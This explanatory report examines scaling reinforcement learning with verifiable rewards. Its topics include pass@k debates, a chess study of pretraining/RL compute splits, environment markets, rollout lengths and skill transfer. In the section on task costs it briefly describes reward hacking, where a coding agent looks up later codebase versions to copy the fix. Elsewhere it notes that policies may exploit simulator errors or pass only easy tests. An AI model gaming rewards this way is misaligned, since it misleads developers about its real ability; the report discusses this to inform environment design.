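*ProRL*, a 2025 project, reported that prolonged training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Cheng and colleagues found that training can widen or narrow this range, depending on the task. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and a copy trained only on maths up to 1,024 attempts at each test problem. On maths tests, pass@1 usually rose and pass@1024 fell, as in Yue and colleagues' results. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. The training data also mattered, since training on maths alone and training on maths with some code moved pass@1024 in opposite directions on one programming test.

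*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of synthetic programming problems that the starting model had failed on every attempt. The reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost perfect. According to Shen and colleagues, the same work found other problems on which training failed outright.

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average, it will fail all of 256 attempts about 97% of the time, but a million rollouts on such problems would include about 100 successes for training to reinforce. Researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning elicits abilities or creates them are therefore partly disagreeing about how rarely a base model can succeed and still be credited with the ability.

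Cheng and colleagues' comparison of solution methods has the same ambiguity. Across 240 questions with 16 responses each, the trained model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses. For one programming question, all 16 base responses compared every pair of positions in a text, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster binary search. If the base model uses a strategy 5% of the time, there is a 44% chance that none of its 16 responses would use it, so many of these strategies may not be new.

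They also prove, in a simplified model, that shifting probability between existing strategies is enough to raise or lower pass@k. Pass@k rises on a problem when training favours a correct strategy that was very rare, and falls when training favours a strategy that doesn't work on that problem.

Guidance from a teacher can help a model with problems at the edge of its ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses pass@k to find these problems, provides teacher guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. However, the new solutions may have come from the teacher, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

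### Combining skills the model already has

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) argued that RLVR teaches models to do this. Later experiments suggest that whether it does depends on what the model has seen before.

*Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems produced large gains when the earlier SFT data included chains of two, but none when it didn't, even though the model could solve the individual problems. The paper acknowledges the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. *OMEGA* (2025) also found that models trained on two maths skills separately, often to an accuracy above 69%, almost always failed when a problem needed both. On problems that required an unfamiliar strategy,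 accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

Training directly on combined tasks works better than training on the separate skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that it also improves the separate skills, while practising only those skills may not be enough for the combined task. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of existing problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on the pairs scored 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on the original single problems.

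Modest improvements at each step could produce that gain, though it may look like a new ability. If the three steps are independent and equally hard, raising the model's accuracy on each step from 74% to 89% would raise its score from 40.3% to 69.4%.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) avoided this problem by looking at the structure of the solutions. In their task, the model combines several numbers into an expression that equals a target. They drew each expression as a tree whose branches are smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems with more numbers than in training and used tree shapes it had not seen there. It learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to do poorly on some lopsided ones. Reusing small calculations in new arrangements is a form of generalisation that pass@k alone would not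 have revealed.

RLVR seems able to expand the range of problems a model can solve if the model already succeeds occasionally or if earlier training has shown it how the parts of a task fit together. It helps much less otherwise. Reinforcement learning compute should therefore produce larger gains after good pretraining, and a study of chess models measured how much larger.

### A joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning

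Shen and colleagues chose chess because they could control all the training data and check every move. They pretrained language models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as text with four tokens per move. They then used SFT to train the models to write out several possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 only if every move in the solution was correct.

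The researchers ran 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters. To describe the results, they extended their log-linear law to include pretraining:

$$R = f\big(L_{\text{pt}}(N,T)\big) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C_{\text{RL}} - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *R* | Pass@1 on puzzles of medium to high difficulty, after reinforcement learning |
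| *N* | Number of parameters in the model |
| *T* | Number of pretraining tokens |
| *L*_pt | Loss after pretraining, measured on human games kept out of training |
| *C*_RL | Reinforcement learning compute, in FLOP |
| *C*_ref | A fixed reference amount of compute, 10²⁰ FLOP |
| *f* | Predicted pass@1 when *C*_RL equals *C*_ref |
| *g* | Gain in pass@1 from each tenfold increase in *C*_RL |

Pretraining appears in both terms. A lower loss raises *f*, the score at a given amount of reinforcement learning. The fitted curve is approximately

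$$f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85\,e^{-12.85L}$$

so reducing the loss from 0.50 to 0.47 raises the predicted score from 24% to 34%.

More pretraining tokens also increase *g*, the gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The researchers modelled *g* as a linear function of log *T* and log *N*, then refitted it four times, leaving out one model size each time. Across these refits, ten times as many tokens added 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points to *g*, while ten times as many parameters added 0.4 to 1.4.

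Suppose *g* is 5 points for a model with a loss of 0.50. Its predicted score is 19% with 10¹⁹ FLOP of reinforcement learning and 24% with 10²⁰. Gaining those 5 points takes another 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of reinforcement learning, or a reduction in loss of less than 0.02.

When Shen and colleagues predicted each run from the other 35, the typical error was 1.9 percentage points. The error rose to 4.8 points when they predicted the 680-million-parameter runs using only runs of other sizes, which is a better guide to how the law performs beyond its data. Pretraining loss was a more accurate predictor of scores after a lot of reinforcement learning than of scores straight after SFT.

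Only the smallest models, with 20 million parameters, trained long enough for their scores to level off. Sigmoid fits to ten of these runs gave estimated ceilings from 12% to 47%, with higher ceilings for models that had lower pretraining loss. Weak pretraining therefore seems to limit the final score as well as the rate of improvement, at least at this size.

### The best split

The researchers used the law to search for the best model size and reinforcement learning share for each total budget. Both rose as the budget grew, with the best share going from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. These are shares of one model's training compute, so they are not comparable with the 55% projected for Anthropic and OpenAI.

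Reinforcement learning's share rises because pretraining has diminishing returns. The fitted loss can't fall below 0.41 however much compute goes into pretraining, and each reduction takes more compute than the last. The log-linear formula puts no similar limit on reinforcement learning, so some of the trend could come from the choice of formula. But the share also rose in the measured runs. For the 20-million-parameter model, it went from 5% to 32% at the best points as the total budget increased.

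Scores change slowly around the best split between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a developer would lose little by missing it slightly. Starting reinforcement learning much too early is a more serious mistake. At small budgets, the extra reinforcement learning did not make up for the weaker pretrained model.

The best split also depends on how performance is measured. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 in every setting, but for the larger models pass@16 stayed almost flat and sometimes fell slightly. More pretraining often raised pass@16 more effectively. A developer who plans to generate many answers and check them should therefore put more of the budget into pretraining than one whose users will see a single answer.

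### Rare correct moves and stronger mistakes

Chess also let the researchers see how reinforcement learning changed the probability of every legal move. They first tested whether reinforcement learning only sharpens the SFT model's preferences. Sharpening means raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which never changes the order of the moves. With a power of 1.35, the best fit late in training, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% would move to 68%, 26% and 6%. Sharpening accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model's choices before and after reinforcement learning.

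On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the SFT model's top three. On harder puzzles, it more often brought a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but it also more often raised the probability of a wrong move the model already favoured, while the correct move stayed outside the top three. In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave a wrong move about 95% probability. The correct move was still unlikely after SFT. Reinforcement learning then made it the top choice, though a different wrong move kept a substantial probability.

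These opposite effects help explain why pass@16 barely moved. They also give both sides of the dispute some support. Reinforcement learning found moves that sharpening alone could not have promoted, but the SFT model had already given those moves some probability. The models improved least on problems with long solutions. They learned to consider more alternatives at each move without looking further ahead, and few of their attempts included a full line of four correct moves.

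### From chess to language models

To see whether the pattern holds for text, Shen and colleagues pretrained a language model with about 1 billion parameters, mostly on mathematical text. They took 14 versions from different points in its pretraining, after 10 to 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RLVR on maths problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after reinforcement learning, and those trained on more tokens improved faster. Because every version had the same number of parameters, Shen and colleagues could not test the effect of model size, and they did not use the experiment to find the best way to split a budget.

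Cursor found a similar relationship in programming. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes how the company continued pretraining Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, on a large amount of code before starting reinforcement learning. To test whether this helped, Cursor gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, three different amounts of the same extra pretraining. Each version then had a short SFT stage and an identical reinforcement learning run. The versions with a lower loss on code after SFT earned a higher reward after the same number of updates.

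Three versions are too few to establish a formula, and the reward at a fixed point is weak evidence of where each run would have levelled off. But the test used a realistic model and realistic tasks, and it suggests that measuring the loss on text from the target subject is a practical check before committing to a long reinforcement learning run.

Cursor's main run also gives some evidence against a strict version of the eliciting view. Both the average score and the best score among several attempts rose during reinforcement learning, so the model became more reliable without narrowing the range of problems it could solve.

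The chess study's general pattern is more useful to a frontier developer than its 28% figure. The researchers fitted the law to runs with at most 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of pretraining and about 10²⁰ of reinforcement learning, and searched budgets up to 10²¹. Pretraining the earlier example model, with 30 billion active parameters, took 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2,700 times the largest budget in the search. Chess also has only 81 tokens and one accepted solution per puzzle, and it requires no knowledge of the world. The law must also eventually fail, as any log-linear law for a pass rate must.

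The study also measures compute in FLOP, and the 28% share would be larger if measured in chip-hours. It includes a separate pretraining run in every model's total, but a developer that reuses one base model for several reinforcement learning runs can more easily justify a longer pretraining run.

### How large the model should be

A pretraining budget can go into more parameters or more tokens. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, named after its model, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best balance is to increase both at about the same rate, keeping roughly 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 30 billion parameters needs 600 billion tokens, and one twice as large needs twice the tokens and four times the compute.

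Shen and colleagues fitted the same kind of law to chess. At the budgets they tested, the best balance had more than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They found no systematic change in this balance when they planned for reinforcement learning after pretraining, and the best number of tokens for a given amount of pretraining compute stayed about the same.

By contrast, Reiner Pope argued in his lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast that frontier models may train on about 100 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla rule recommends. A smaller model takes less compute for every token it generates, both in reinforcement learning and when serving users, so it can be worth pretraining one for longer than the rule suggests.

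To estimate how much longer, Pope assumed that a developer minimises total cost by spending about equally on pretraining, reinforcement learning and serving. He used the usual FLOP counts for training and generation, and guessed that chips are only about 30% as efficient when serving. Setting the two costs equal gives

$$6N D_{\text{pre}} = \frac{2N D_{\text{serve}}}{0.3}$$

where *D*_pre and *D*_serve are the numbers of tokens. The model's size cancels, and the number of pretraining tokens comes out at about 1.1 times the number served. The number of reinforcement learning tokens should be similar or somewhat lower.

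Pope then guessed that a frontier model generates 50 million tokens per second for two months before a newer model replaces it, or roughly 200 trillion tokens in total. If the model has 100 billion active parameters, the Chinchilla rule recommends 2 trillion pretraining tokens, a hundredth of what it would generate. Dwarkesh Patel, the host, had heard that one frontier model trained on 150 trillion tokens, but he gave no source.

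Pope calls his inputs guesses, and equal spending is only a rule of thumb. It minimizes the total cost when the two costs are inversely proportional. If the first cost is instead inversely proportional to the square of the second, the cheapest plan spends twice as much on the second. Pope also points out that a model may be too weak to release, which makes it risky to plan around its expected traffic.

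Shen and colleagues looked for the best score from a fixed training budget, while Pope looked for the lowest total cost, including serving. In the chess runs by Shen and colleagues, larger models gained slightly more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, even though each of their rollouts took more FLOP. The runs gave no reason to choose a smaller model for reinforcement learning alone, so Pope's case for one depends mainly on serving costs.

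A model's ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens with 49 billion active parameters, or about 670 tokens per active parameter, which is 34 times the Chinchilla rule of about 20. Counting all 1.6 trillion of its parameters gives about 21. Hoffmann and colleagues studied models that use every parameter for every token, so their rule can't be used to decide which count is right.

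Serving matters much less for a model that a developer trains only as a teacher. It scores or writes training data for a limited time, so proportions closer to those in the chess study may suit it. The developer has a stronger reason to keep the student model small, because users will talk to it.

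## What limits the compute RLVR can use

A developer that gives RLVR a quarter of its training budget will waste much of that compute if there are too few tasks of the right difficulty, if the policy can't attempt a task many times in parallel, if the policy learns too little from each attempt, or if rollouts take too long.

### The supply of tasks

A policy learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves, so it runs out of useful tasks as it improves. The 2,000-update run in the earlier FLOP example draws 512 prompts per update, or about a million in total. According to SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train V3.2. That run would go through a set of this size about 40 times, and many of the tasks would become too easy long before the end.

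Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and environment suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Several wanted tasks that the policy solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested discarding a task once its pass rate reaches around 70%. A few tasks that the policy can't solve yet are useful, because some become solvable later in the run. But a task with a pass rate of zero may be broken, so a careful supplier has a second expert solve it without seeing the answer.

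Microsoft AI screened tasks during the training of MAI-Thinking-1. The policy made 16 attempts at each task, and 128 more only if the pass rate fell within a set range, so a rejected task took 16 attempts instead of 144. The screening can also reject useful hard tasks. If the policy solves a task 2% of the time, 16 attempts have a 72% chance of containing no success, so a range that excludes zero would reject most tasks of this difficulty, even though 128 attempts would have a 92% chance of containing at least one success.

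Developers can produce coding tasks automatically. SemiAnalysis describes SWE-rebench, a project that started with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). It kept a pull request only if the change made at least one failing test pass and broke nothing else. This and other filters left 21,336 tasks, under 5% of the total. Another project, SWE-smith, adds faults to working code, which produces many more tasks from the same codebase. SemiAnalysis believes private code is now valuable enough for buyers to acquire failed start-ups to get it.

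Outside coding, people still design many of the tasks, and data companies have shifted towards this work. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane, who leads Scale AI's work on agents and environments, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. This is a share of one supplier's work, so it is weak evidence about compute. SemiAnalysis reports that several AI developers mostly stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed much of it, so its mix of work may not be typical.

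### What tasks cost

More than 35 companies sell environments, by SemiAnalysis's count. The table combines its figure for websites with prices from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

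A copied application can support hundreds of tasks. If a $300,000 copy supports 300 tasks, it adds $1,000 to the cost of each one. Coding environments often contain only one task each, because setting up a codebase takes little work.

These prices are small compared with what the largest developers pay for compute. Barber and Denain cite a report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. They put OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 at $19 billion. Anthropic is smaller, but it would still spend far more on compute than on environments.

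Good tasks are harder to buy. The interviewees said that finding experts was easier than managing them, checking their work and making sure they didn't have a language model write the tasks. They also said that the most important quality of an environment is that it resists reward hacking. For example, a coding agent can look up later versions of the codebase and copy the fix. Suppliers need many rounds of testing to fix such flaws, so a developer that doubles its budget can't expect twice as many good tasks straight away.

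Poor tasks also waste compute. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a developer would spend $480 on compute per task in one run, or $2,400 if it reused the task in five runs. They assume 64 rollouts per task, 500,000 tokens per rollout and $15 per million tokens, the price xAI charged for Grok 4's output. They argue that saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself would therefore make little sense, and forecast in August 2025 that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task.

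The estimate depends on the number of rollouts. Erdil and colleagues take their figure of 64 from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek reports 16 per question for R1-Zero, which would reduce the cost of one run to $120. Microsoft AI's figure of 144 would raise it to $1,080. The price of Grok 4's output also includes xAI's profit, so it measures a developer's real cost only if the developer could have sold the same compute to customers. Erdil and colleagues published the estimate through Mechanize, which sells environments and would gain from higher prices. Their reasoning still holds if the estimate is lower, because a broken task wastes the money spent on it and the compute used for every attempt.

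### Tasks that are hard to replay

A verifier is of limited use unless the policy can attempt the same task many times in parallel, each time from an identical starting point. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, calls this requirement "grindability". It is easy to meet in coding, where a thousand agents can each get their own copy of a codebase.

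The essay's test case is computer use, in which an agent operates websites and applications much as a person would. Success is often easy to check, since an order has either gone through or not, yet models have improved more slowly at computer use than at coding. The essay attributes this partly to the tasks being hard to replay. For example, Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout. Barber and Denain report that Amazon already blocks most AI agents and has sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping agent.

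Copied websites solve the problem only if they behave like the originals. A researcher at one AI developer told Barber and Denain that many copies are too buggy to be useful. Barber and Denain expect models to build accurate copies once they are good enough at coding, and say that rebuilding an application would also be a good coding task.

The slow progress in computer use is only weak evidence for the argument. The essay lists other possible causes, including a shortage of good image and video data in pretraining and the large amount of context that video takes up. The market for environments supports a more modest claim, that developers can buy replay in software if they have the money. OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites, according to SemiAnalysis, and developers can reuse such copies for later models.

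Replay is much harder when an attempt involves the physical world. SemiAnalysis says a single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours, often days. At $500 per experiment, 64 attempts at one task would cost $32,000, not counting compute. One remedy is to test ideas in simulators first and run only the most promising in a laboratory. Periodic Labs, a start-up building its own laboratory, plans to do this. Simulators let the policy learn from far more attempts, but it may also learn to exploit the simulators' errors.

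Some tasks can't be repeated. A court case or an election happens once, its result may take months or years, and no one can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether that decision mattered. The essay proposes that models learn from their work for users, where much of this information first appears. It says the compute a developer uses to serve users currently does little to improve the model. RLVR as developers now run it can't directly use the experience a model gets from serving users, because each request happens only once and often has no verifier.

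### How much a rollout can teach

If the policy succeeds with probability *p*, a pass-or-fail reward carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This is the entropy formula from earlier, applied to two outcomes and measured in bits. It gives 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.47 at 10% and 0.08 at 1%. The length of the rollout makes no difference, so a software task with 100,000 tokens and an arithmetic problem with 100 have the same limit.

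Next-token prediction supplies much more information than the reward in RLVR. OpenAI's recent base model has a log-perplexity of about 0.76 on the company's internal code, which is 1.1 bits per token if the logarithms are natural. At that rate, 100,000 tokens of such code contain about 110,000 bits of information that the model did not already predict. A rollout of the same length also contains plenty of text, but the policy generated that text itself, so the reward is the only new information.

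As rollouts get longer, the same compute therefore provides fewer bits of feedback. As a result, the model improves more slowly per FLOP on long tasks, even when its success rate is well above zero.

However, the number of bits is a poor measure of how much the policy improves. Many of the bits in ordinary text encode names, wording and other details that don't help with a task, while the reward depends only on whether the attempt succeeded. If a base model can already produce eight equally plausible approaches to a type of problem, 3 bits are enough to identify the right one. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, made a large gain in competition maths from 5.3 million rollouts, which at one bit each supplied at most about 660 kilobytes of information about correctness.

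How developers choose tasks also suggests that some bits are more valuable than others. A task with a 70% success rate provides 0.88 bits per rollout, six times as many as a task with a 2% success rate. Yet one of Barber and Denain's interviewees would discard the easier task and keep the harder one, presumably because the policy has more to learn from it.

Several methods provide more information per rollout. A verifier that reports how many of ten tests passed can provide up to 3.5 bits, if all eleven results are equally likely. However, the policy may then learn to pass only the easy tests. Step-by-step rubrics and on-policy distillation provide more than one score per rollout.

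### How long a rollout takes

Lambert reproduces measurements that Microsoft AI took from a million rollouts in one day of a production run. The last column shows how long 2,000 updates would take if each update waited for a rollout of median length and the update itself took no time.

| Type of task | Median time | Turns | Days for 2,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 | 3 |
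| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 | 10 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 | 17 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 | 47 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 | 71 |
| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 | 81 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 | 129 |

A synchronous run on software tasks could make only about 15 updates a day, so 2,000 updates would take roughly 130 days. The run would actually take longer, because this estimate uses the median rollout time and a synchronous run has to wait for the slowest rollout.

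Extra chips help only a little, because they let the model run more rollouts at once but each rollout still has to go through its turns in order. A developer can speed up each rollout by running fewer on each chip at once, but this raises the cost per token. Faster tools also help, since a software rollout averages about 22 seconds per turn, including the time spent running tools.

Asynchronous training helps more, but only as long as the rollouts don't become too outdated. If a rollout lasts for time *D* and the trainers can get at most *k* updates ahead, then *S* updates take at least

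$$\frac{S\,D}{k}$$

With 93-minute rollouts and a lead of four updates, 2,000 updates take at least 32 days instead of 129. A lead of eight worked as well as four in Khatri and colleagues' maths runs and would reduce this to 16 days, but agent tasks with hundreds of turns may need a smaller lead. If each task takes a whole day, 2,000 updates would take 500 days with a lead of four.

Other techniques reduce the time that chips spend waiting. *APRIL* (2025) describes a method that starts more rollouts than an update needs, stops once enough have finished, and continues the incomplete ones later. It reports up to 44% more rollouts in the same time. SemiAnalysis says sending new parameters to the generators during a rollout can double the number of updates in the same time. Neither technique makes an individual rollout much shorter.

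Long runs also need many chips to keep working together. Microsoft AI's largest reinforcement learning job used 4,864 chips, 4,096 of them for generation, and at that scale some failed regularly. Its software sends interrupted requests to other machines and also checks whether training has stalled even when every machine seems healthy. Republic World's *Microsoft Bets Big on AI* reports that the system, called Rocket, can now support runs of several weeks or months.

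Rollout time limits the number of updates more than it limits the total compute. A developer who has time for only 500 updates can use as many FLOP as 2,000 updates would have taken by putting four times as many rollouts into each one. Khatri and colleagues found that larger batches helped in their runs, but they did not test the much larger batches that day-long tasks might require. If the extra rollouts come from new tasks, the developer also needs more tasks for each update.

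### Whether skills transfer to other fields

The number of tasks a developer needs also depends on how well skills transfer between fields. If training on code also improved a model's accounting, a developer could train only on fields where tasks are plentiful. Otherwise, someone has to build accounting tasks too.

Cheng and colleagues gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same maths training as Qwen3-14B-Base. Both improved at maths, but on many tests in other fields one model improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but didn't help in every other field. A developer therefore can't assume that a gain on one model will carry over to another.

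They explain this with their idealised model of strategy choice, in which the policy carries its preference for certain strategies into new tasks that resemble the training problems. Let *S* be the set of strategies that training favours most for a new task, and *M* the set that actually works there. After long training, the probability of choosing a strategy that works is

$$\frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

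where π₀ is the base model's probability of choosing from each set. Suppose the base model chooses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and training favours A and B. If only A works on the new task, the chance of choosing it rises from 50% to 62.5%. If B and C both work, the chance of choosing either falls from 50% to 37.5%. If only C works, it falls from 20% to zero. The same training can therefore help one field and harm another.

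Transfer seems more reliable between closely related tasks. Microsoft AI trained MAI-Thinking-1 on software tasks but not on environments like those in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work on a command line. The model still scored 46.0%, close to the 46.4% DeepSeek reported for V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat MAI-Thinking-1 by 13.1 points on this test but by 6.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, which is closer to MAI-Thinking-1's training. The wider gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0 suggests that transfer was incomplete, although the companies tested their models with different software.

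Microsoft AI also found that skills can fade when training moves to other tasks. In a last round of reinforcement learning on safety and style, performance on complex reasoning slowly declined unless some science and coding tasks stayed in the mix. *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how the company extended a coding model to spreadsheets. The model's coding skills may have been a good starting point, but Microsoft AI still built an Excel environment and trained the model further in it.

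People who sell training tasks also describe transfer as limited, though they have a commercial reason to do so. Rane told Kantrowitz there was proof of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but transfer less well than others. *The data black hole at the center of AI*, another essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast's website, cites job advertisements for experts in tasks as narrow as turning old documents into polished Word files. This hiring suggests that developers don't expect general training to teach these skills, although they may just find it quicker to train on them directly.

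Limited transfer lets RLVR use more compute, because each field needs its own tasks and rollouts, but it also means that each FLOP improves a narrower range of work. Developers can train models directly in fields such as accounting, where they can build environments. In fields where nobody can replay the tasks, such as running a business or an election campaign, RLVR can help only through transfer from other fields. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the leading developers' strategy as a bet that this transfer will be strong enough, and calls the outcome an open empirical question.
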